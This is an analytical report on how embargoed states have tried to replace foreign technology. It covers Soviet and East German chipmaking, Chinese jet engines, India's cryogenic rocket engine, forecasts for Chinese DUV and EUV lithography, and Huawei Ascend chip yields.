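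The plant at Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, shows that buying equipment did not guarantee output. The Soviet Union bought a complete factory from Japan to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires and withstands radiation well. The Japanese handed it over in December 1976 with enough documentation to build duplicates. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year, more than the plants in Japan could make. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, about 4% of its rated output for that period. According to the CIA's information, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese firm itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

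The Soviet military still had computers. The CIA judged that there were enough for high-priority projects that needed only a few, and that civilian industry and the bloc's other members would bear the shortages. Soviet missiles each carried three computers to make up for unreliable parts, while American missiles carried one. Prioritization and redundancy work for hundreds of processors, but not for the number that a frontier training run needs.

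### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany had a much stronger industrial tradition than the Soviet Union, including the optical firm Carl Zeiss in Jena. According to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin, the party leadership learned in 1977 that the country trailed the best foreign microelectronics by up to nine years. The leadership then started a microelectronics programme because Japanese firms had begun to sell machine tools with computerised controls, and East Germany needed microprocessors to keep exporting its own.

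The East German leadership had hoped to share the work with its allies and buy licences in the West, but the Soviet military guarded its technology even from East German firms that worked for it, and CoCom blocked most of the licences. So East Germany, with fewer than 17 million people, tried to make nearly the whole range of components itself. Roesler reports estimates that it met between 50% and 83% of its own needs, while West Germany, with a far larger economy, met 20% to 30%.

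East Germany spent about 20 billion marks on microelectronics research and development between 1981 and 1988, according to Stokes (2000), *Constructing Socialism*, a history of East German technology based on the state's own archives. The sector received about 7% of all industrial investment from 1986 to 1990, according to the encyclopaedia article *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*. That share is plausible, because the programme for the most advanced chips alone would have taken nearly 4%. Stokes reports that this programme had 6.4 billion marks for plant from 1987 to 1990, and figures that the Politburo saw in 1988 imply total industrial investment of about 43 billion marks a year.

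On 12 September 1988 the head of Carl Zeiss handed East Germany's party leader, Erich Honecker, what was presented as the first sample of a one-megabit memory chip. Honecker declared that only the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union shared East Germany's ability to develop such technology at home. But Siemens and Philips had already shown a prototype with four times the capacity in March 1987, as the Los Angeles Times' *A European group developed a new computer chip* reported. According to *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, a catalogue entry by the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a German computer museum, staff swapped the sample for a similar part shortly before the ceremony, and one of them kept the original. Stokes thinks the prototype Honecker took to Moscow that autumn may have come from the West.

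The obstacles to mass-producing the chip matter more than where the sample came from. A report from early 1988 found that, by the end of 1987, the factories had not achieved stable production at acceptable yields even of the 64-kilobit chip, which was two generations older than the megabit chip. The megabit project lacked about half of the equipment for a pilot line and nearly a third of its staff.

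*Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988* (Mittag and Honecker, 1988), a set of papers for the party leadership, reports that the chip required 84 types of production equipment. East Germany had agreed to develop 29 of them, the Soviet Union 33 and other allies 7, leaving 15 that nobody in the bloc had taken on. In 1987 the Soviet Union also delivered only 60% by value of the electronic components it had promised.

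East Germany relied on its secret police, the Stasi, and on a trading agency that specialised in evading the embargo to get what the bloc could not make. Both were good at obtaining samples and blueprints. At the end of 1985 the ministry ordered the computer maker Robotron to stop trying to develop its own 32-bit computer and copy an American one, the VAX 11/780 made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Robotron's engineers protested that the design would be ten years old by the time they finished, but the ministry preferred it because domestic factories could supply three quarters of the components. Robotron showed its copy to the press in May 1987, but the government forbade the television crew to film the smuggled DEC machines the engineers had worked from.

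Engineers could not learn how to manufacture chips from samples. When the head of East Germany's chip combine visited the president of Toshiba in March 1981, he asked for a study visit to Toshiba's chip works, an American-made exposure machine and advice on yields of 16-kilobit memory chips. Toshiba agreed to most of this but hesitated over the equipment. Within a year, American pressure had made further deals of this kind impossible. The economist Joseph Berliner had observed in 1976 that a finished chip does not reveal the tightly controlled process that made it. Much of the knowledge needed to run that process is tacit, which is also why former ASML staff have mattered so much to China's EUV project.

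Production machines were harder to smuggle than samples, and less useful once they arrived. East Germany paid more than the market price for them and got no installation help, servicing or reliable supply of spare parts. In January 1989 the Stasi reported that series production of the megabit chip was in danger because one machine was missing, a high-voltage implanter, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Agents had bought one in the United States and sent it to Argentina, planning to route it through Morocco, but the aircraft never received permission to take off.

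The cost of the chips is harder to establish, but about twenty times the world price is a better estimate than a hundred times. A popular comparison sets a production cost of 534 marks for the 256-kilobit chip against a world price of 5 to 7 marks, a multiple of 76 to 107. Roesler gives a multiple of 15. Most of the difference probably comes from currency conversion. East German accounts recorded world prices in units worth one West German mark, and by the late 1980s planners valued that unit at about 4.4 East German marks. Converted at that rate, 534 marks becomes about 121, and the multiple falls to between 17 and 24.

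Small batches explain much of the cost gap. Roesler reports output of half a million 256-kilobit chips per factory, when the international threshold for economical production was 120 million. If cumulative output differed in the same proportion, the learning formula would give a cost nearly six times the leader's. Poor yields, old equipment and expensive inputs would have to account for the rest of the gap.

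The losses were hidden by exports to a protected market of socialist trading partners, who had few other suppliers. Robotron computers worth 100 marks at domestic prices earned East Germany 442 marks there. In 1988 Günter Mittag, the party's economics secretary, used such figures to reject a proposal by the chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, to stop building new component factories and invest the money in mechanical engineering. By 1989 East Germany was about four years behind in components, seven in computers and thirteen in telecommunications.

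### How much the embargo caused

The CIA's 1985 assessment lists nine reasons why Soviet computers lagged, and the embargo is not one of them. Managers had to meet output quotas and gained nothing by taking risks on new products. Secrecy kept institutes from knowing about each other's work, so they duplicated it. Designers handed over products that factories could not make, and users had no effective way to report faults. Yerevan supports this diagnosis, because the bloc had legally bought a modern factory there but could not supply it with good enough metal.

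East Germany's experience suggests a larger role for the embargo. Its planners had succeeded, at great expense, in building a steel industry to get round Western restrictions, but Roesler argues that the embargo did irreparable damage in microelectronics. He contrasts East Germany with Siemens, which was also behind in the early 1980s but caught up by licensing foreign technology, some of it from Toshiba. A licence came with engineers, service and spare parts as well as drawings.

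Stokes places more of the blame on East Germany's own choices. He thinks it should have left the most advanced chips to larger countries and spread ordinary electronics through its industry. West Germany had 111 computer-aided design and manufacturing systems per 1,000 employees in 1985, while East Germany had eight in 1987. He also thinks covert supply did harm, because research teams that could count on the Stasi for a foreign sample had less reason to solve their own problems.

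The effects of the embargo and central planning cannot be cleanly separated, because every country in the bloc faced both. South Korea faced neither. Samsung entered the memory business in 1983 with a 64-kilobit design licensed from the American firm Micron, and within about ten years it was the world's largest maker of memory chips. The contrast gives some idea of the combined effect of embargo and planning. I think planning explains most of the gap in volume and quality, while the embargo did the most damage where production depended on a few machines that nobody in the bloc could make.

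This limits what we can learn about China from the Soviet record. Chinese chipmakers compete with one another and sell into an enormous home market, so China should avoid much of the lag that central planning caused. But in any economy, low production volume would reduce yields, and dozens of specialised machines would be difficult to replace at once.

### Why stolen designs may help less than they used to

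In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, draw on observations like these to make the general argument that latecomers' advantage has shrunk as weapons have become more complex. They are responding to an older view that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader paid to discover.

Their argument starts from the number of parts. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s had about 300,000. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 runs on more than five million. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts, since 300 parts form about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs that do, because a small error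 in one component can ruin the performance of another.

The knowledge engineers gain this way stays largely with the teams that did the work. Stolen drawings don't include it, as Pakistan found with its centrifuge plans, so a copier depends on the laboratories, suppliers and skills it already has. According to Gilli and Gilli, Imperial Germany needed only a few years to build a rival to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the necessary skills. China, they argue, struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive espionage and access to foreign suppliers.

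The argument applies to products whose complexity keeps rising. Gas centrifuges are not a counterexample, because small teams found them easier to build over time while the basic design stayed simple. Advanced chips do keep getting more complex. According to Stokes, Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, took nine person-months of engineering labour, and its first 32-bit design, ten years later, took a hundred person-years.

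### Chinese engines and stealth fighters

Jet engines are a good test because China has badly wanted them for a long time. The turbine blades of a modern fighter engine work in gas hotter than their alloy's melting point. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal, which resists stretching under heat, and protect it with a ceramic coating and fine internal channels that carry cooling air. A rival can cut a blade open and measure everything in it without learning how to cast thousands of them with few rejects.

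China began work on its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s, but the engine reached service in quantity only around 2010, and early versions were unreliable. Meanwhile, China bought Russian engines, even for the Russian fighters it built under licence. Its J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017, still with Russian engines. An improved WS-10 replaced them around 2020. The more powerful WS-15, which China had intended for the J-20 from early on, was flying in the aircraft by 2023, and photographs from 2025 suggest that it has gone into production. The equivalent American engine entered service with the F-22 in 2005, so China's lag was about twenty years in engines, compared with about eleven for the aircraft as a whole.

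Espionage did not close that gap. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court in 2016 to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft, including the F-22. In 2021 another American court convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal engine technology from General Electric. How much the stolen material helped is unknown, but China still needed decades of development.

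Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh contested Gilli and Gilli's argument in the same journal later in 2019. The choice of test is open to dispute, because the J-20 is not a copy of the F-22. China does not need a copy, only aircraft that can fight near its own coast alongside missiles and radar. Events since 2019 have also favoured China. The United States stopped building F-22s after fewer than 200, and by most estimates China now has more J-20s than that. In December 2024, two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft appeared in flight.

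These developments weaken any claim that complexity keeps followers out for good, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it slows them down. China built a competitive aircraft by importing engines, the hardest component, until it could make its own, which a fully cut-off actor could not have done. Its civil aviation still depended on imported engines in 2025, when the United States suspended exports of engines for the C919, China's new airliner. The suspension lasted only weeks, but China had no certified engine of its own to use instead.

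### India's rocket engine

India spent two decades replacing one component that a supplier had agreed to provide and then withheld. In 1991 its space agency ordered two cryogenic rocket engines, and the technology to make more, from the Soviet Union. These engines burn liquid hydrogen, stored at about −253°C, with liquid oxygen, and let a rocket carry much heavier satellites into high orbits. The United States said the deal broke international controls on missile technology, and imposed sanctions in 1992. In 1993 Russia withdrew the technology but agreed to sell finished rocket stages instead.

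India started its own rocket engine project in 1994. Although the engine closely followed a Soviet design from the 1960s, its first flight failed in April 2010. The second succeeded in January 2014, twenty years after the project began. Engineers get few chances to learn from rocket engines, because an agency builds only a handful and each flight test uses up a whole rocket. India also had less reason to hurry than an actor with no engines, because from 2001 it could fly its rockets with stages bought from Russia.

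Despite the delay, the engine was still useful, even though it was based on a 1960s design, because satellites in 2014 needed much the same push into orbit as they had in 1994. Indian engineers had meanwhile been developing a larger cryogenic engine of their own design, which worked on its first orbital flight in 2017.

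## Building lithography machines without ASML

India had to replace a single engine and needed only a few copies. China is trying to replace lithography machines that ASML keeps improving, and it would need hundreds of them. China has far more money for the task than India had and has owned ASML's older machines for years, but it still lags further in lithography than in any other kind of chipmaking equipment.

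### How a machine prints a chip

A chipmaker builds a processor in dozens of layers. For each layer, it coats a silicon wafer with photoresist and loads the wafer into a lithography machine. In a DUV machine, laser light shines through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and lenses project the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. The light changes the resist chemically, so a developing fluid washes away parts of it and leaves the pattern. Other machines then etch the uncovered areas or deposit new material on them. The lithography machine prints one 26 by 33 millimetre rectangle at a time, which sets the maximum size of a logic die.

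How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on the light and the lens:

narrowest line = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* reflects the quality of the process. For dense lines in a single exposure, *k* cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and the water under the lens raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, above the limit of 1 in air. The narrowest possible line is therefore about 36 nm wide, and factories achieve about 40 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with a numerical aperture of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nm.

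Process node names no longer match the sizes of a chip's features. The densest wiring on a 7 nm chip has lines about 20 nm wide, half the narrowest width an immersion machine can print in one exposure. Chipmakers without EUV make lines this narrow by multipatterning, which builds up one layer in several passes. They can split the pattern between two or more masks and print the lines of one between the lines of another. Or they can print a coarse pattern once, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the original line, which leaves two thin lines in place of a thick one.

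Multipatterning takes more machine time, because a layer that needs three exposures occupies a machine three times as long. It also requires very good overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up one exposure with another. ASML's best immersion machines print 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). A 5 nm misalignment might not harm a 28 nm chip but could ruin a 7 nm one. Every pass also adds defects. If each pass spoiled 1% of the chips, thirty extra passes would leave 74% working.

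Chipmakers that can buy EUV machines use them to avoid multipatterning. In July 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that memory makers were replacing multipatterning with cheaper single EUV exposures (Tom's Hardware, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, 2026). Asia Times puts the limit of commercial DUV production at about 5 nm.

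### Why each part is a separate bottleneck

An EUV machine has to make its 13.5 nm light from plasma because no practical laser produces that wavelength. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), lasers fire at molten tin 50,000 times a second and heat it to 200,000°C, and the resulting plasma gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors lose about 30% of the light at each reflection, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. The source must be powerful enough to make up for these losses, and ASML's production sources emit roughly 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware.

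The mirrors are hard to polish and coat, and Zeiss takes months to make them. The stages, the moving tables that carry the wafer and the mask, require precise mechanics and measurement. At 330 wafers an hour, a machine prints about nine rectangles a second, each within a few nanometres of its proper place. ASML pulled ahead of Canon and Nikon after 2003 with a machine that had two wafer stages, so it could measure one wafer while exposing another.

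The chemistry of EUV photoresist has to work with fewer photons. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose of light contains about a fourteenth as many. With fewer photons, the exposure is less even, which roughens the edges of the printed lines. The resist has to limit this roughness, and a company that makes good DUV resist would still have much to learn about how to do that.

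A country could solve three of these problems and still have no usable machine. A machine could also be precise but too slow. In 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced an electron-beam machine called Xizhi that reportedly draws lines 8 nm wide, much finer than any immersion machine can print in one exposure. But *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that an electron beam draws a pattern point by point. That makes the machine useful for research and for making masks, but far too slow for mass production.

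### The forecast of June 2026

The AI Futures Project has made the most explicit forecast of when China will overcome these problems. It predicts when chipmakers will use Chinese machines in large-scale commercial production, at 7 nm for immersion DUV and at 5 nm or better for EUV. A machine that only emits light or prints a few working chips does not count. ASML first had such EUV machines in 2006, thirteen years before its customers used EUV commercially.

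Both of the project's methods use ASML's history as a benchmark. The industry-level method starts from the year China began work on a technology and adds the time the world's industry took to get from first work to commercial use. The product-level method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML and its customers needed from there.

| Milestone | Method | Early date | Late date |
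|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Industry | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Product | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Industry | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Product | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

For immersion DUV, the industry-level calculation ends in 2018, when TSMC began commercial production at 7 nm. That was 30 years after Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research and 27 years after ASML shipped its first commercial one. China's state-backed lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was founded in 2002 and sold its first DUV machine in 2011. The product-level calculation starts from a prototype by Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, which SMIC was testing in 2025. The project considers it similar to ASML's machines of 2007. From that year, it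 took ASML eight years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm and TSMC eleven years to begin 7 nm production.

An industry consortium began commercial development of EUV in 1997, and TSMC used it at 5 nm in 2020, 23 years later. China's effort began either in 2015, when a national industrial plan made EUV a goal, or around 2021, when Huawei took a central role. The product-level dates are based on equating a Chinese prototype completed in 2025 with demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

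The project then lists reasons to adjust these dates. China could be faster because it knows which approach worked, can hire ASML's former staff and can take apart the ASML machines it owns. Its national chip fund has about $48 billion for its current phase, with lithography as an explicit target, and Chinese chipmakers may want more than 100 machines a year, whereas ASML's early EUV customers wanted tens. AI could speed up writing the software, which runs to millions of lines in an EUV machine, and better simulation could replace some experiments. How much AI will help is one of the largest uncertainties, though it can't do much to shorten the months it takes to make a mirror.

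Most of the reasons for delay arise after a machine is built. Engineers improve a lithography machine by running it in a working factory, but Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a domestic one. Chinese factories also have less experience than TSMC, so their engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step has spoiled a wafer. Many of China's suppliers have grown out of university laboratories, whereas ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss and Trumpf.

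### How much one company's history can show

The ranges in the forecast are narrower than the evidence justifies. Pairing SMEE's founding with the 27-year gap gives 2029, while pairing its first DUV sale with the 30-year gap gives 2041. The EUV dates are just as sensitive to which ASML machine we compare with China's prototype. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. If China's prototype is closer to that machine than to the 2006 ones, the product-level method gives 2044 instead of 2037 to 2039.

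ASML is also a single case, and one that succeeded. Canon and Nikon never turned EUV into a commercial product. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's forecast objected that, with only one example, the upper bound might be "never". I think that is unlikely for a country with China's resources, but leaving out the failures does make the forecast too optimistic about China.

The project leaves out Nikon's immersion machines because ASML has nearly the whole market, and this omission may have the opposite effect. Nikon's machines lost to ASML's in an open market, but a Chinese chipmaker with no alternative could still start large-scale production on a machine that TSMC would have rejected.

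The biggest assumption is that a follower needs as long as the pioneer did. The earlier embargoed programmes do not support any fixed ratio between the two times. Small teams with a published design built centrifuges in about two years, while China's fighter engines took decades even though engineers could examine foreign ones. Lithography is more like the engines, because the difficulty is in manufacturing rather than basic design. ASML's history is a good reason to doubt any claim that China will be self-sufficient in lithography this decade, but it is too little evidence to separate an estimate of 2031 from one of 2036.

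### The first Chinese immersion machines

On 27 July 2026, a month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had taken in engineers from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Reuters's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had already delivered the first five machines.

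ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 130 immersion machines for the year and planned to increase it by 30% in 2027, to about 170. If Aishengna meets its targets, its output will be about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and 12% in 2027. The 2027 target is doubtful because some critical parts still come from Japan and delays at local suppliers have already held back production.

These reports are strong evidence that China can build immersion machines in series. They also weaken the argument that Chinese chipmakers will refuse to use domestic machines, since SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT are the first customers. They do not refute the AI Futures Project's forecast, because its milestone is large-scale commercial production at 7 nm and chipmakers are still testing these machines at 28 nm. The machines can in principle reach 7 nm by multipatterning, but nobody has published their speed or overlay,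 which determine whether multipatterning is economical.

The news justifies a small revision. The AI Futures Project expected Yuliangsheng to offer a machine similar to ASML's 2009 NXT:1950i in about 2027. If Aishengna's machines are that good, they arrived a year early. ASML needed six years to get from the NXT:1950i to a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began production three years later. The same intervals counted from 2026 give a range of 2032 to 2035, a year earlier than the original product-level range.

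Domestic machines could also help China make more 7 nm chips before they can print the hardest layers. Only the densest layers of a 7 nm chip need multipatterning, so a factory could use Chinese machines for the easier layers, or for older products, and keep its ASML machines for the densest ones. Layers printed on different machines are harder to align, but domestic lithography could still start to matter for AI chips before the forecast's milestone.

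China depends much more on the lithography machines it already has than on the new ones it makes. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, November 2026), a pseudonymous article, cites an estimate of 350 advanced ASML machines in operation in China. At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need more than seventeen years to replace them, even if its machines were just as fast. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, as the MATCH Act would require, Chinese factories would have to keep them running with outside engineers and second-hand parts, as some already do. A total embargo would also cut off the Japanese parts that go into China's new machines.

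### Other forecasts

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS concluded in September 2026 that China would manufacture immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years but would not have a viable EUV machine within ten. They compared patents on light sources and lasers and placed China roughly where ASML stood in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. ASML's EUV machines went into mass production fifteen years after that, so at the same pace China would reach that point in 2041.

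UBS and the AI Futures Project broadly agree on EUV. Their DUV dates are closer than they look, because UBS forecasts when China will manufacture the machines, while the AI Futures Project forecasts when it will use them to make 7 nm chips in quantity. Patents are a weak guide to either milestone, because they show that engineers have worked on a problem but not that a factory can depend on the result. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about China, predicting fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His prediction is compatible with the other forecasts, since ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for thirteen years.

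The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by an American research organisation, tried to avoid such ambiguity by asking whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026, and EUV machines capable of at least 90 before 2030. *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares the answers of an online crowd with those of a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and revise. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the two groups named similar factors and the panel was slightly more accurate. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because only the DUV question had reached its deadline. The 140-wafer threshold is still useful, but outsiders cannot tell whether Aishengna's machines meet it until Aishengna publishes their speed.

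China will most likely use its own immersion machines for commercial 7 nm production in the early to mid-2030s and its own EUV machines for 5 nm production in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Both estimates depend on China keeping roughly the foreign access it has now.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China's EUV project had relied heavily on that access. A team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. It produces EUV light but had not made any working chips by the time of the report. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

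The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines while a camera over each desk films the work, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. This is a sensible way to learn some of what can't be learned by inspecting a finished part, but it has limits. The researchers have struggled to match Zeiss's optics, and people with knowledge of the project say this is the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines.

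China began recruiting chip experts working abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Recently retired ASML engineers born in China were prime targets because they knew a great deal and had fewer professional ties restraining them. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and later recognised former colleagues also using false names. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV sources in eighteen months.

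ASML can do little to stop China from recruiting its former employees. European privacy law limits how far it can track them. In 2019 it won $845 million in court from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer went bankrupt and still works in Beijing. China has also hacked ASML several times, according to the AI Futures Project. Stolen files probably help less than recruits, for the same reason that stolen engine data did not enable China to build an engine. Recruits have helped a Chinese chipmaker before, when Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, brought engineers with him to SMIC and helped turn it into a serious competitor.

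### A domestic light source

In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. It uses tin plasma, as ASML does. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports an output of 15 watts and puts mass production three to five years away. The output is a fortieth of what Tom's Hardware gives for ASML's sources, so each exposure would take about forty times as long with the same mirrors and resist. The company lists continuous operation of more than 100 hours, but a factory needs a source that runs for months. EconoTimes could not confirm that the listed model was the one on show (*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026).

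Other Chinese groups have more powerful light sources than Langdao's. Tom's Hardware reports about 100 watts from a team at Harbin Institute of Technology. Lin's team converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5%. Langdao's progress is in domestic content, which matters more than power for judging what China could do under a stricter embargo. But a scanner also needs optics, which remain weaker than the light source.

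South Korean experts suspect that such announcements are partly political. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said China may hope to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He added that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had not yet heard of it being used in mass production. State-funded teams also need results to show. These are good reasons to discount exhibits and press releases, but they apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, which China kept secret.

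ASML is also improving its machines. Its next generation, High-NA EUV, has mirrors with a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which lowers the limit in the formula from about 10 nm to 6 nm. Intel was using it in volume manufacturing by September 2026, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. A Chinese EUV machine in 2038 might match what ASML's could do in 2020. That would be enough to reach a fixed goal, but it would leave China's chipmakers far behind.

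### Etching, deposition and photoresist

China has done much better with other chipmaking machines. Domestic suppliers accounted for 35% of Chinese chipmakers' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The domestic share exceeded 40% in etching and in deposition, which adds thin films of material to the wafer. It was 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, where the domestic machines were mostly for older chips and packaging. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, overtook America's KLA in 2025 to become the fifth-largest in the world.

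Most of these sales are domestic. Fang reported a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Chinese firms' share of the world market for deposition machines rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024, while American firms held 61%. Chinese chipmakers buy domestic machines partly because new factories have had to source at least half of their equipment in China since the end of 2025. But the memory maker YMTC, which once bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers, is moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

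Export controls helped create this market, but they did the same for lithography, so something else must explain the difference. A chipmaker can try a new etching machine on one undemanding step and move it to harder ones as it improves. Several companies around the world already make competitive etching machines, which suggests the skills are less scarce than ASML's. The progress also indirectly helps with lithography, because multipatterning replaces finer printing with more etching and deposition.

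Chinese producers of photoresist remain marginal even in resists for DUV, and they have barely begun research on resists for EUV. Chipmakers have little reason to leave a Japanese supplier that works, because changing resists means adjusting the exposure and etching steps and risking wafers in the process. Resist also expires within months, so it is hard to stockpile. Even a wholly Chinese scanner would therefore become unusable soon after Japan stopped selling resist to China.

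In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked the government to consolidate them. For the five-year plan that runs to 2030, they proposed securing a domestic supply chain for 28 nm chips, stabilizing production at 14 nm and starting trials of a fully domestic 7 nm line. Even if China meets these goals on time, in 2030 it will only be testing a domestic line for a process that TSMC ran commercially in 2018.

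## Producing AI processors and memory in volume

China cannot yet build advanced lithography machines, but it can make AI processors with the ones it has bought. Huawei's Ascend series is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's processors. The number Huawei can make depends on how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer and how much high-bandwidth memory is available to package with them.

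### From wafer to finished processor

To make Ascend processors, SMIC builds up circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc 300 mm across, then tests the dies and cuts them apart. A packaging firm mounts two good logic dies with their memory in a single package. Each stage ruins some of the product. Late losses cost the most, because a failed package wastes all the good parts inside it.

On the wafer, most losses come from defects such as stray particles and misprinted lines. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is

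Y = exp(−A × D)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. *A* × *D* is the average number of defects on a die, and the exponential gives the chance that a die has none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that gets half of its small dies right gets only a quarter right at twice the size.

Huawei has switched to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C of 2025 had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because TSMC had made many of the larger dies and Huawei now relies mostly on SMIC. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the change raises the yield from about 26% (exp(−1.33)) to about 45% (exp(−0.8)).

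Smaller dies also waste less space at the wafer's edge. A wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies, of which 21 would be good, or 143 of the smaller ones, of which 64 would be good. If one package in five then fails, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, a wafer gives about 8 of the old processors or 26 of the new. Each new processor has only 60% as much silicon, so the amount of silicon in working processors per wafer rises about 1.8-fold.

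The formula slightly underestimates the yield of AI processors, because designers include spare arithmetic units and switch off the faulty ones, as Nvidia does on the H100. SMIC's defect density is not public, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC did from equivalent processes. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) attributes low and inconsistent yields to SMIC's use of ASML's DUV machines beyond what ASML intended.

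SMIC makes the Ascend 950 with its N+3 process, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin processors fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this two-to-one advantage until 2030, because SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser. Some reports class N+3 as 5 nm and others as 7 nm, so density is a better guide than these labels. TrendForce rated SMIC's older N+2 process, rather than N+3, as the advanced Chinese process with the best stability and yield.

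SMIC is also slower than TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. The longer production time slows learning, though it does not in itself reduce monthly output. If engineers wait for finished processors to see the effect of a change, they can run one or two trials a year at SMIC and four at TSMC. Tests during production give them some answers sooner.

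Even so, SMIC probably has enough capacity for Huawei's AI chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC will be able to produce 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and describes this estimate as conservative. At 26 processors per wafer, making a million Ascend 950s a year would take about 3,200 wafers a month, or 5% of that capacity. With twice as many defects, it would take 12%.

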